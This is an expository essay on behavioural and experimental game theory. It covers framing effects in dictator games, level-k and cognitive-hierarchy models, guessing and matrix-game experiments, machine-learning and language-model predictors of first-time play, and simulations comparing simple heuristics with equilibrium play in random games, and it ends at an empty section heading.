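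In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List let some dictators take money from the other player. Both players already had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. That fell to 35% when they could also take $1, and to 10% when they could take all $5. Nicholas Bardsley's *Dictator game giving* (2008) reports similar experiments in which the option to take reduced giving.

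These results are hard to reconcile with any ordinary preference about final amounts of money. A dictator who would rather give $1 than keep everything should not stop giving because a meaner option is added. But the added option changes how her choices look. Giving nothing looks greedy when it is the least generous option, but decent when she could have taken money from the other player. Sen's last apple works in the same way. Bardsley concludes that dictator giving may partly be an artefact of the experiment, since someone who is handed money and asked how much to share can guess what she is expected to do.

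Presentation also affects how much people give. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that dictators leave significantly more for the other person when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain. The Fehr-Schmidt function implies no difference, because the gap between the players is the same either way.

These results mean that the amount someone gives in one version of the game is a poor measure of a general taste for giving. They don't mean that people are secretly selfish, because dictators who click the button and then choose the equal division give up a dollar to be fair, even though they have an obvious excuse not to.

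### From the laboratory to everyday conduct

Steven Levitt and John List, in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), argue that laboratories may exaggerate social preferences. Participants know that someone is watching them, the stakes are often small, and the experimenter chooses their options. One of their main examples is List's work with sports-card dealers. In a laboratory-style experiment, dealers who received generous offers supplied better cards in return. In the marketplace, out-of-town dealers, who had little reputation to protect there, reciprocated much less when buyers could not verify the quality.

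Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared what people did in several games with whether the same people gave or helped when an opportunity arose outside the games, and with what they said they had done in the past. The games predicted both poorly. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the average correlation was about 0.14, which means behaviour in the games accounted for only about 2% of the differences between people.

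Part of the reason may be that a single decision is a noisy measure of a person's disposition. Whether someone gives to a charity collector today also depends on whether she is in a hurry. In a 2023 study, Xinghua Wang and Navarro-Martinez had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts over 14 days. The games predicted any single act poorly, but they predicted behaviour much better when the researchers averaged over many rounds and many acts. So the games do seem to measure a real disposition, though an experimenter can learn very little about it from one choice in one game.

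Fehr and Charness view the evidence from outside the laboratory more favourably, and conclude that social preferences help to explain why workers resist wage cuts and why unequal pay damages morale. This is compatible with the weak correlations, because firms that avoid cutting wages are responding to how a whole workforce would react, and do not need to know which workers care most about fairness.

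### When a richer objective function is worth having

Suppose a responder rejects an offer of 30%, and a theorist infers that her α is at least 0.75 and says she rejected the offer because she dislikes being behind. This only restates the rejection, because he inferred her dislike from it. If she then accepts 30% from a computer, he can add a term for intentions, and another for the size of the stakes. His model will then fit everything she has done so far, but he will be no better at predicting what she will do next.

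Even for predicting ordinary ultimatum games, α may be unnecessary. A proposer who knows how often people in his town reject each offer can choose the best offer without a theory of why they reject it, and those rejection rates will probably be a better guide than an α from a meta-analysis.

The rejection rates can't be used to predict what will happen when the rules change, for example if a second proposer arrives, the responder loses the power to reject, or a worker who accepts a low wage can choose how hard to work. The Fehr-Schmidt function gives a prediction in each case, and it gets the direction right in the first and third without changing its parameters. It fails when the change affects what a choice reveals about the person who makes it, as with the computer, the unclicked button and the option to take.

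## First-time play in guessing and matrix games

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Nearly everyone wants to win, so the uncertainty is about how they reason, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game has an easy decision but it is unclear what she wants.

The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and a player gains nothing by naming a higher number. If everyone sees this, the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and so on toward 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

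But 0 is a good choice only if the other players reason almost as far. Level-k theory describes where people stop reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level plays the best reply to the level below. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to name 33 and so names 22, and a level-3 player names 15. A level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k, if we ignore the small effect of a player's own number on the average.

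### What people guess

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) tested this version with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium, in the first round. The average was 36.7, which made the target about 24.5, so anyone who had played the equilibrium would have been far off. The best choice was close to level 2, and about a quarter of the players chose a number in that region.

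Nagel also ran the game with a target of half the average, where level 1 players name 25 and level 2 players name 12.5. The average choice fell to 27, and in both versions almost half the choices were near level 1 or level 2, with few in between. The clusters moved when the fraction changed, which is better evidence for level-k than one version alone would give. But the fit is loose, since many choices were not near any level, and in the two-thirds version one player in ten named a number above 67.

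Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the numbers on the blackboard after each one. These are the median choices in the two-thirds version:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| Second group | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| Third group | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Fourth group | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 |

Nagel found little sign that people were learning to reason further ahead. If the starting point in each round is the previous round's average instead of 50, the most common choice stays about two steps below it throughout, so people did roughly the same amount of thinking from a lower starting point. Nagel's preferred explanation for the groups' movement towards the equilibrium is a simple learning rule that doesn't require anyone to work the equilibrium out. A player whose number was too high cuts further below the last average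 next time, and a player whose number was too low cuts less. About 73% of players' adjustments fitted this rule.

In a third version, the target was four thirds of the average. Everyone naming 100 is then an equilibrium, and 100 was already the best choice by the second round. The share of players who named it rose from 16% in that round to 59% and then 68% in the next two. A fixed best choice is easier to find than one that keeps moving. A few of the players who still avoided 100 were not trying to maximise what the experimenter assumed. They wrote that they were trying to lower the average, or that a share of a split prize was too small to be worth giving the obvious answer.

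### Two refinements of level-k

A level-2 player thinks that everybody else is at level 1, which is a strange thing to be sure of. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead replies to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ)/k!

The model's only parameter, τ, is the average level of the players. Camerer and colleagues found that a τ of 1.5 often works well, which puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. In the guessing game, a level-2 player now believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names two-thirds of that, about 27, instead of 22.

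Neither model lets a player above level 0 make a mistake. Quantal response models do, by assuming that people choose better options more often, though not always. With two options, A and B, the usual formula is

probability of A = 1/(1 + e^(−η × (value of A − value of B)))

where the values are expected payoffs and η measures how sharply the player responds to them. With η = 0.1, a player picks A 62% of the time if it is worth 5 points more than B, and 88% of the time if it is worth 20 points more. When η is 0 the choice is a coin toss, and when η is very large the player almost never errs. Quantal response can be added to level-k or to equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make errors but have correct beliefs about how often everyone else does.

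Under the formula, the more a mistake lowers a player's payoff, the less often the player makes it. A Nash equilibrium depends only on which option is best, not on how much better it is than the others.

### Payoff changes that should not matter

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports experiments on games in which people play close to equilibrium. When Goeree and Holt changed a payoff, the equilibrium prediction failed. Their subjects were economics students who played each game once for cash, after some practice with a different game.

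One pair uses the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost two travellers' identical antiques and asks each to claim a value between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed more also pays an amount R to the other. If the other traveller claims 300, claiming 299 yields 299 + R, which is more than the 300 from matching him whenever R is above 1. The same reasoning applies to every claim above 180, so 180 is the only equilibrium for any such R.

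When R was 180, nearly 80% of the students claimed 180, the lowest amount allowed, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, about the same proportion claimed 300, the highest allowed, and the average was 280, even though the equilibrium was the same.

The size of the possible mistakes explains why. Suppose a student claims 300 and the other claims 180. She receives 180 − R, but would have received 180 by matching the other's claim, so her high claim costs her 5 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180. If the other student also claims 300, she gets 300. Goeree and Holt describe a snowball effect, in which each player's tendency to err upwards gives the others a reason to claim more.

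Another set uses matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and in the basic game each player earns either 80 or 40 cents, with opposite interests. Goeree and Holt then changed only what Row earns when the outcome is Top and Left:

| Row's payoff for Top and Left | Row players who chose Top | Equilibrium | Column players who chose Left | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
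| 80 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 44 | 8% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

Anyone can guess that Row will go for the 320. The theory predicts otherwise because, in a mixed-strategy equilibrium, Row's probabilities have to make *Column* indifferent between Left and Right. Column's payoffs have not changed, so Row's probabilities should not change either. Column is the one who should adjust. If q is the probability of Left, Row is indifferent when

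320q + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/8. The Column players came close to this, while the Row players were nowhere near their own prediction.

The Row players' choices were sensible, since most of them picked the option that earned more on average in both games. When Columns chose Left 16% of the time, Top was worth about 85 cents and Bottom 74. In the last game, Columns chose Left 80% of the time, which made Bottom worth 48 cents and Top 43.

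Level-k fits behaviour in the middle game fairly well. A level-1 Row expects Column to choose Left half the time, and so chooses Top. A level-2 Column expects Top and chooses Right. A level-3 Row expects Right and chooses Bottom, but only one Row player in 25 chose Bottom.

In the basic game, the equilibrium prediction that players would choose Top 50% of the time was almost exactly right. Goeree and Holt suspect that this kind of success is a coincidence, since the payoffs are symmetric and errors in either direction cost the same. Such a success is hard to cite as support for the theory, because players who tossed a coin would also choose Top half the time.

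### Contests between predictors

Goeree and Holt picked their games to show the theory at its best and worst, so their results don't show how well it does on an ordinary game. Researchers have since tried to find out by collecting data on how people play large numbers of games and comparing how well different models predict their choices. In an early study of this kind, published in 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang recruited players online. The study contributed 200 games and 8,250 choices to the pool of data that later researchers have used.

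*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. It used 2,416 computer-generated games with two options per player and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people online. Each person played 20 games against different opponents and saw no results until the end. The study then tested how well models predicted the share of people choosing each option in games not used to fit them.

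The 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues reports how much of the variation between games each model explained:

| Model | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 78% |
| Level 1, with errors and dislike of risk | 75% | 25% |
| Level 2, with errors, beliefs about others' errors and dislike of risk | 79% | 21% |
| The same level-2 model, with error rates that vary by game | 88% | 12% |
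| Neural network with no theory built in | 92% | 8% |

By another measure, average squared error, equilibrium did worse than always predicting an even split (0.163 against 0.088). Equilibrium often predicts that everybody will choose the same option, which produces a large error when many people don't. The sample also favoured equilibrium somewhat, because Zhu and colleagues left out games, such as matching pennies, that have only a mixed equilibrium.

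A rough calculation from the published error figures suggests that chance accounts for more than half of the 8% that the neural network could not explain, because the observed shares come from about 39 choices per game. For games of this type, researchers can already predict what a crowd will do about as well as possible. Predicting one person is harder, because if 60% of people choose A, a guess of A will still be wrong for 40% of them.

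The network's predictions are hard to interpret, so Zhu and colleagues tried to find out what it had learned. They took the level-2 model and let a second network set its error rates separately for each game. This closed most of the gap between the level-2 model and the first network, which suggests that the older models went wrong mainly by assuming that people are equally error-prone in every game. For instance, people respond more accurately when one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, and less accurately when the game takes more steps of reasoning.

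Zhu and colleagues used such features to build an index of game complexity. In 500 new games, people took longer over the more complex ones and felt less sure of their answers, but both correlations were weak, at about 0.23. The index also explains only a third of the variation in the error rates that the network estimated. Some of these errors may be deliberate choices. One of the strongest features in the index was how far a player's highest possible payoff exceeded the other player's. The model has no term for fairness, so it would count a player who gave up money to avoid an unequal result as having made a mistake.

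### What level 0 does

Level-k theories define the higher levels in much more detail than level 0, on which all the others depend. Random choice is a convenient assumption for level 0, but people who aren't thinking about their opponent still notice features of the game, such as the largest number in the table.

An earlier neural network, GameNet, learned level-0 behaviour from data and added strategic reasoning on top. It predicted well, but D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that its supposedly nonstrategic level-0 part was flexible enough to predict an opponent's move and reply to it. Nobody could therefore tell which part of the network was responsible for the strategic reasoning. Their own network, ElementaryNet, prevents this by first reducing the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number, such as their sum or difference. That leaves too little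 information to work out both what the opponent wants and the best reply.

D'Eon and colleagues tested the networks ElementaryNet and GameNet on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies, including those by Goeree and Holt and by Fudenberg and Liang. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a two-parameter cognitive hierarchy model. With one level of strategic reasoning added, it predicted as well as GameNet. Adding second and third levels made its predictions worse, possibly because the model became flexible enough to fit noise in the data.

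This is good evidence that people playing a game for the first time think about their opponents, and that modelling just one step of this thinking helps prediction a lot if the model has a realistic level 0. The comparison doesn't show how much of the variation remains unexplained, because it ranks the models by squared error without estimating how well a perfect model could do. ElementaryNet is also only partly interpretable. It starts from simple quantities that anyone can see, such as a player's own payoff or the sum of both players' payoffs, but how it turns them into choices is as opaque as before.

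### Language models as stand-ins for players

All these predictors need data from games much like the ones they predict. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) wanted predictions for games that nobody had played, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in place of the players.

They began with a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The obvious request is 20, so 19 suggests one step of reasoning, 18 two and 17 three. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16. Among 108 students, only 7% asked for those amounts, and nearly three quarters asked for 17, 18 or 19.

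Arad and Rubinstein then gave other students a version in which asking for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This doesn't change the equilibrium, because nobody asks for 11 in it. But the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, another large shift that equilibrium theory rules out.

Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o instructions based on level-k, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and found the mixture of instructions that best matched the 108 students' choices. They also tried instructions with no theory behind them. When they told the model to play various historical figures, the best mixture was mostly Julius Caesar, and it fitted poorly. Telling each copy to always request a particular number reproduced the original data perfectly but failed on the variants.

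For the main test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random and had about three people play each one. The level-k agents, which they had built months earlier, assigned on average 1.38 times as much probability to people's actual choices as equilibrium did. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.54 against GPT-4o without the instructions.

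Those ratios overstate how well the agents predicted play. The agents beat the assumption that every option is equally likely by a factor of only 1.22, so equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy did worse than that assumption. The cognitive hierarchy also had to use τ = 1.5 from older experiments, and a value fitted to these games might have improved its predictions. In games with up to about 20 options, 24% of people chose the option the agents rated most likely, and 53% chose one of the top three. With only three players per game, the data can't show how much of the remaining behaviour was predictable.

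How GPT-4o finds the obvious starting point in a game is hidden, even though the plain-English instructions make this method look more interpretable than a neural network. GPT-4o had to supply the starting point itself because, in many of these games, the theory does not specify what level 0 would do. Manning and Horton acknowledge this when they explain why they could not test ordinary level-k.

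Using a stronger language model might not help. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared people with several newer models at repeated rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. The best models won more often than people did and tracked the opponent's play in more elaborate ways. A model that plays better than people is a worse stand-in for them unless someone teaches it to make their mistakes. Wang and colleagues also took a different route to interpretability, having an AI system write short programs that predict the players' moves and rewarding it for accuracy and simplicity. The programs predicted better than the standard models, and a researcher can read them line by line. But the programs describe how people adapt over 300 rounds, not how they choose a first move.

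### When should anyone expect equilibrium?

Binmore's reply to most of this evidence is that people can be expected to play an equilibrium only if the game is reasonably simple, the rewards are adequate and the players have enough time to learn by trial and error. First-time players have had no chance to learn this way. The rewards in the online experiments were also tiny. Zhu and colleagues paid one cent per point for one game in 20, so a choice worth 10 extra points raised a player's expected earnings by half a cent.

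Results from two games support him. Players in the guessing game started far from equilibrium but got much closer within four rounds, and play in the market game with competing proposers reached equilibrium quickly.

The traveller's dilemma is a harder test, because the rules stay the same while the penalty varies. Monica Capra and colleagues had people play it repeatedly with changing partners and claims between 80 and 200, so the equilibrium was 80 throughout. Goeree and Holt give the average claims in the last three rounds:

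| Penalty R | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

With penalties of 50 and 80, play ended up almost exactly at the equilibrium, as Binmore would expect. With a penalty of 5, the average claim started at about 180 and rose to 196 by the fifth round. The game was simple and these players had time to learn, but they learned to move away from the equilibrium, and they earned more than twice what they would have earned there.

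Binmore could answer that a penalty of 5 is not an adequate reward. This answer has some merit. If the other player claims 195, cutting one's own claim from 195 to 194 raises one's payoff from 195 to 199 when the penalty is 5, and to 274 when it is 80. But "adequate" then has to mean that the best choice pays noticeably more than the alternatives, and researchers have to specify how much more before they see the results. Otherwise any failure to reach equilibrium would count as proof that the rewards were too small. Quantal response comes closer to meeting this requirement, because η measures how strongly people respond to a difference in payoffs. Goeree and Holt report that a quantal response equilibrium was close to the final claims in these experiments, both where play converged on 80 and where it did not.

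Goeree and Holt note that the anomaly in matching pennies with unequal payoffs persists when people play repeatedly, as Jack Ochs found in 1995. Raising the stakes may not remove it, because in a mixed equilibrium Row earns the same from Top and Bottom and so has no direct reason to choose them in the equilibrium proportions. The only pressure comes from Column, who can exploit a Row player who favours one side, but only after noticing the pattern. People with years of practice against opponents who study them, such as professional athletes, might feel that pressure more.

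Nagel mentions that experience had not brought people to equilibrium in two other games, the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round and the centipede game. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a growing sum, or to pass. Backward induction implies that the first player should end it at once, but people usually pass. In both games, as in the traveller's dilemma with a small penalty, players earn more by staying away from the equilibrium together than by reaching it. In the guessing game they gain nothing by staying away, since the prize is the same whatever the winning number is. This difference in payoffs fits the evidence at least as well as simplicity does, although the market game is a partial exception, because proposers kept bidding until they had almost nothing left.

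Binmore's conditions are a sensible guide to when equilibrium might predict behaviour, but they exclude many of the situations to which people apply game theory. Goeree and Holt studied games played once partly because economists apply the theory to elections, military campaigns, legal disputes and auctions of broadcasting licences, where few people play the same game often enough to learn it.

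## Simple rules against equilibrium play in random games

People who play a game for the first time seldom choose as equilibrium theory predicts, but this need not lower their payoffs, since their opponents seldom do so either. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) measured how well other ways of choosing would pay by simulating millions of random one-shot games in which ten decision rules played each other. Most were heuristics, meaning simple rules that ignore some of the available information.

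The simulation was partly a reply to the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In *Thought in a hostile world* (2003), he argues that thinking is a response to threat, and that enemies make life hard partly by lying and hiding. He expected simple rules to fail against rivals, though they may work when nobody is trying to outwit the person using them. He wrote, "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Tit-for-tat's success does not answer his objection, because the rule relies on seeing what a partner did before.

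Hertwig and Herzog (2009), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, had argued the opposite, that social intelligence does not differ in kind from other intelligence and that simple heuristics can explain much of both. They hold that a rule's success depends on how well it fits the environment where someone uses it, and that no rule is rational or irrational in itself. Psychologists call this view ecological rationality.

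### Ten rules in one game

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig illustrate the rules with a game in which Row chooses Up, Middle or Down and Column chooses Left, Center or Right:

| | Row's payoff: Left | Row's payoff: Center | Row's payoff: Right | Column's payoff: Left | Column's payoff: Center | Column's payoff: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 58 | 32 | 94 | 57 | 89 | 41 |
| **Middle** | 34 | 23 | 37 | 46 | 31 | 16 |
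| **Down** | 70 | 41 | 23 | 74 | 12 | 53 |

| Rule | What a player who follows it chooses | Row's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any option, with equal chances | Any |
| Best best case | The option with her highest possible payoff | Up |
| Best worst case | The option whose lowest payoff is highest | Up |
| Level 1 | The option with the highest average payoff | Up |
| Equality | The option with the smallest gap between the two players' payoffs | Up |
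| Joint total | The option with the largest sum of both players' payoffs | Down |
| Dominance-1 | As level 1, after crossing out the opponent's dominated options | Down |
| Level 2 | The best reply to level 1 | Down |
| Level 3 | The best reply to level 2 | Down |
| Equilibrium | Her part of a Nash equilibrium | Down |

A level-1 Row ignores Column's payoffs and picks Up because her own payoffs average 61 there, compared with 31 for Middle and 45 for Down. A level-2 Row averages Column's payoffs, finds that Left has the highest average, and picks Down because 70 is her best payoff against Left. Down and Left, which gives Row 70 and Column 74, is also the only equilibrium. Neither player can do better by changing their choice alone.

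Down is the better choice here. Up is attractive because of the 94, but Row gets that only if Column chooses Right, which is worse for Column than Left whatever Row does. If Column follows any of the nine rules other than random choice, he picks Left or Center, and Row loses 12 or 9 points by choosing Up. This example therefore counts against level 1, and the simulation shows how typical it is.

### Random games and three ways to keep score

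The games varied in three ways. Each player had between 2 and 20 options. Up to 80% of the payoffs were hidden, and players filled the gaps with estimates based on the payoffs they could see. The correlation between the two players' payoffs was −0.5, 0 or 0.5, so their interests were mostly opposed, unrelated or mostly aligned. These settings combine into 969 environments, and Spiliopoulos and Hertwig drew 25,000 games for each. Payoffs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100.

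They judged the rules by three measures. The first is a rule's average payoff against all the rules, including itself. The second is its average payoff against whichever rule is worst for it in that environment, which suits a player who wants protection more than a high average. The third is how highly the rule ranks across every possible mix of opponents, on a scale from 0 (always last) to 100 (always first).

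All three measures of robustness count only a player's own payoff, so none covers everything a player might want. The equality rule does hardly better than random choice by this standard, though someone who disliked unequal results would score it differently.

### What the rules earned

| | Average: opposed | Average: neutral | Average: aligned | Average: all | Worst opponent: opposed | Worst opponent: all |
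|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 40.8 | 27.7 | −21.6 | 8.2 |
| Level 1 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 27.4 | −23.5 | 7.9 |
| Level 2 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 38.5 | 24.7 | −39.1 | −7.8 |
| Level 3 | 12.1 | 21.6 | 37.3 | 23.6 | −2.1 | 6.6 |
| Joint total | 3.4 | 20.4 | 44.8 | 22.8 | −9.8 | 2.7 |
| Equilibrium | 1.9 | 18.7 | 43.1 | 21.2 | −8.7 | 2.2 |
| Best worst case | 12.5 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
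| Best best case | 5.4 | 14.2 | 32.2 | 17.3 | −8.6 | 3.8 |
| Equality | −3.6 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 1.7 | −13.1 | −4.6 |
| Random | −4.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 1.3 | −15.3 | −5.4 |

Level 1 and dominance-1 have the highest overall averages. They also rank highest across all mixes of opponents, with scores of 76 and 81, compared with 54 for equilibrium. The two rules seldom differ in large games, where few options are dominated.

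They do not lead in every type of game. When interests are aligned, a player does best on average by aiming for the highest joint total, and equilibrium comes second. When interests are opposed, level 1 falls to −23.5 against the worst possible opponent, below even random choice. Only the best-worst-case rule stays above zero there, and it also has the highest worst-opponent score across all games. In neutral and aligned games, level 1 and dominance-1 are easily the safest rules. Level 1 earns at least 22 on average against its worst opponent, while equilibrium earns less than 10.

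The best-best-case and best-worst-case rules are as simple as level 1 but have much lower averages, so simplicity alone does not explain the ranking. Those two rules base the choice on a single payoff, whereas level 1 uses all of a player's own payoffs.

### Why ignoring the opponent can pay

A player can do well in a game without considering what the other player wants. A calculation for neutral games with ten options and no hidden information shows why.

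The highest of ten random payoffs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a player who knows which column her opponent will choose can expect about 154 by picking the best payoff in it. A level-1 player instead picks the row with the highest average payoff. The average of ten payoffs has a standard deviation of only 100/√10, or about 32, so she can expect about 49, whichever column her opponent picks.

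Suppose a player guesses one column and picks the best reply to it. She earns 154 if she is right and 0 on average if she is wrong, because a row that is good in one column is no better than any other row in the other columns. If she is right with probability *p*, she expects 154*p*, which beats level 1 only if *p* is above 49/154, or about 32%. For games with *n* options, the threshold is 1/√*n*.

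She could also weight each column by its probability instead of staking everything on one. If the other nine columns are equally likely, this earns

154 × √(p² + (1 − p)²/9)

| Chance that the guess is right | Level 1 | Best reply to the guess | All columns weighted by their chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 15 | 49 |
| 20% | 49 | 31 | 51 |
| 40% | 49 | 62 | 69 |
| 100% | 49 | 154 | 154 |

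Level 2, level 3 and equilibrium play are each a best reply to one specific guess about how the opponent will play. In the simulation's neutral games, level 2 earned 74.5 against level 1, about three times what level 1 earned against itself. Against most other rules, level 2 earned between 8 and 25, usually less than level 1 earned against the same rules.

Unlike the cognitive hierarchy model, none of the ten rules weighted the opponent's options by unequal probabilities. The last column of the table suggests that a player with even rough knowledge of her opponents could beat level 1 by doing so. The simulation is therefore better evidence against overconfident guesses about the opponent than against thinking about the opponent at all.

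Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, connect this with an older result about prediction. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that formulas giving every clue the same weight predict surprisingly well. Under some conditions they predict better than formulas with weights fitted to data, because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data. In general, the more uncertain the situation, the better simple rules do compared with complex ones.

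Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also hid some payoffs and checked how often each rule led to the same choice as it would with every payoff visible. Level 1 did so 35% to 37% of the time, depending on how far interests were aligned, and equilibrium 17% to 28%, compared with 14% for random choice. One wrong estimate barely changes an average of many payoffs, but it can create or destroy an equilibrium. Stability is useful only if the original choice was good, and the equality rule, which was the most stable at 39%, earned almost nothing.

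Level 1 is also more fragile than equilibrium because it depends on the size of the payoffs, while an equilibrium without randomising depends only on their order. If the 94 in the example were below 44, a level-1 Row would switch to Down, but the equilibrium would be the same. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig state that drawing payoffs from a uniform distribution would not change the ranking of the rules, because the rules' choices do not depend on such differences in size. This reason holds for equilibrium and the two single-payoff rules, but not for level 1. A few very large payoffs could dominate level 1's averages, so the ranking might be different in games where one outcome matters far more than the rest.

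### How much the mix of opponents matters

A rule's average result depends on how common each opponent is. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig gave every rule an equal share of the opponents, except level 1 and dominance-1, which got half a share each. They reasoned that these two make nearly the same choices in larger games, and level 2 is the best reply to level 1, so with full shares level 2 would in effect meet its ideal opponent twice.

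They describe the effect of this decision as a small boost for level 2, but their published results for each pair of rules point to a larger one. With ten full shares, level 2 averages 30.0 across all environments, compared with 27.5 for dominance-1 and 27.2 for level 1. The same results imply that, if the other eight rules are equally common, level 2 beats level 1 once more than about one in six opponents use level 1 or dominance-1.

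Halving the shares is defensible when nothing is known about the opponents. But in the experiments that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list, level 1 is the most common rule more often than any other. So someone facing ordinary people for the first time can expect to meet it often, and would probably do better to reason one step further. Readers can try other mixes in an interactive tool that accompanies Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's book chapter, *Strategic uncertainty and incomplete information* (2019).

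The joint-total rule's earnings depend even more on the other player's rule. Two players who both use it earn 73.9 each in neutral games and 114.3 in aligned ones. No other rule in the simulation earns more against a joint-total player, even when interests are opposed. But against a level-1 player, joint-total earns only 13.4 in neutral games. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig suggest that if successful rules spread, either joint-total or equilibrium players could take over a population once they were common enough. They expect level 1 and dominance-1 to remain competitive in many other environments, but they did not simulate this.

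### What held the equilibrium rule back

The equilibrium rule in the simulation used only pure equilibria, in which each player makes a definite choice. Many games have no pure equilibrium, and in those the rule picked every option with equal probability.

Many games have no pure equilibrium, so the equilibrium rule has no recommendation and chooses at random. With neutral interests and nothing hidden, 13% of games with two options have no pure equilibrium, rising to about a third of large games. With opposed interests, the figure is 21% for two options, 55% for four and 93% for twenty. Averaged over all sizes, the rule had no recommendation for about 77% of opposed games, so its score of 1.9 there mostly reflects how poorly random choice does.

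Spiliopoulos and Hertwig left out mixed equilibria for two reasons. Listing every equilibrium of a single game with 20 options takes a computer more than eight hours, and, as Rubinstein has remarked, people find it hard to believe that they make important decisions at random. These are good reasons to doubt that people use mixed equilibria in a game they play once, but weaker reasons to conclude that equilibrium strategies earn little, because a player who had such a strategy would not have been choosing blindly.

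The simulation also favoured equilibrium in games with several equilibria. The rule picked the one with the highest joint total, so two players who used it and saw the same payoffs never aimed for different equilibria, whereas real players might.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also repeated the analysis using only games in which the players could find a pure equilibrium. In these games, equilibrium joined the top group, the rules within 5% of the best, on the average measure, whether interests were opposed, neutral or aligned. The group also included level 1 and dominance-1 in opposed and neutral games, and the joint-total rule in aligned ones. Against the worst opponent, equilibrium still did clearly worse than level 1 and dominance-1.

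So a player who uses one of these simple rules earns only a little less on average than one who works out a pure equilibrium, and saves a good deal of effort. This conclusion is more modest than the main results suggest, and it applies to a population in which few people play the equilibrium. In neutral games, an equilibrium player earned 50.7 against another equilibrium player, about twice what a level 1 player earned against the same opponent.

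### Opponents who can predict the rule

Hertwig and colleagues present the simulation as a test of Sterelny's objection. The simulation shows that simple rules can cope with not knowing how an opponent thinks and, on average, even with many opposed interests. But level 1 scored −23.5 against level 2, whose user predicts exactly what a level-1 player will do, and this result fits Sterelny's warning.

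In neutral games, a player isn't harmed when a level-2 opponent predicts her move. He chooses the best payoff for himself, which has no systematic effect on hers, and she earns 23.4, about what she earns against anyone else. When the players' interests are opposed, the outcome that is best for him tends to be bad for her.

Even a level-2 player is a mild opponent, since he cares only about his own payoff. An opponent who wanted to hurt a level-1 player and could see her payoffs would pick the worst payoff for her in the row she was going to choose. In a game with ten options, this would leave her with about 49 − 154 = −105 on average.

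A player can protect herself against such an opponent by randomising. If she can see all her payoffs and uses the right probabilities for each game, she can guarantee herself an average of zero over these random games, whatever the opponent does. The average is zero because high and low payoffs are equally likely, so a contest in which one side tries to raise her payoff and the other tries to lower it favours neither. The simulation had no rule that randomised in this way, so its worst-case measure leaves out the best defence as well as the most dangerous opponents.

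Sterelny's objection also involves rivals who tamper with information. In the simulation, payoffs went missing at random, whereas a rival would hide the ones that mattered most. None of the ten rules involved lying or bluffing, so the part of his objection about catching liars remains untested.

### Copying whoever did better

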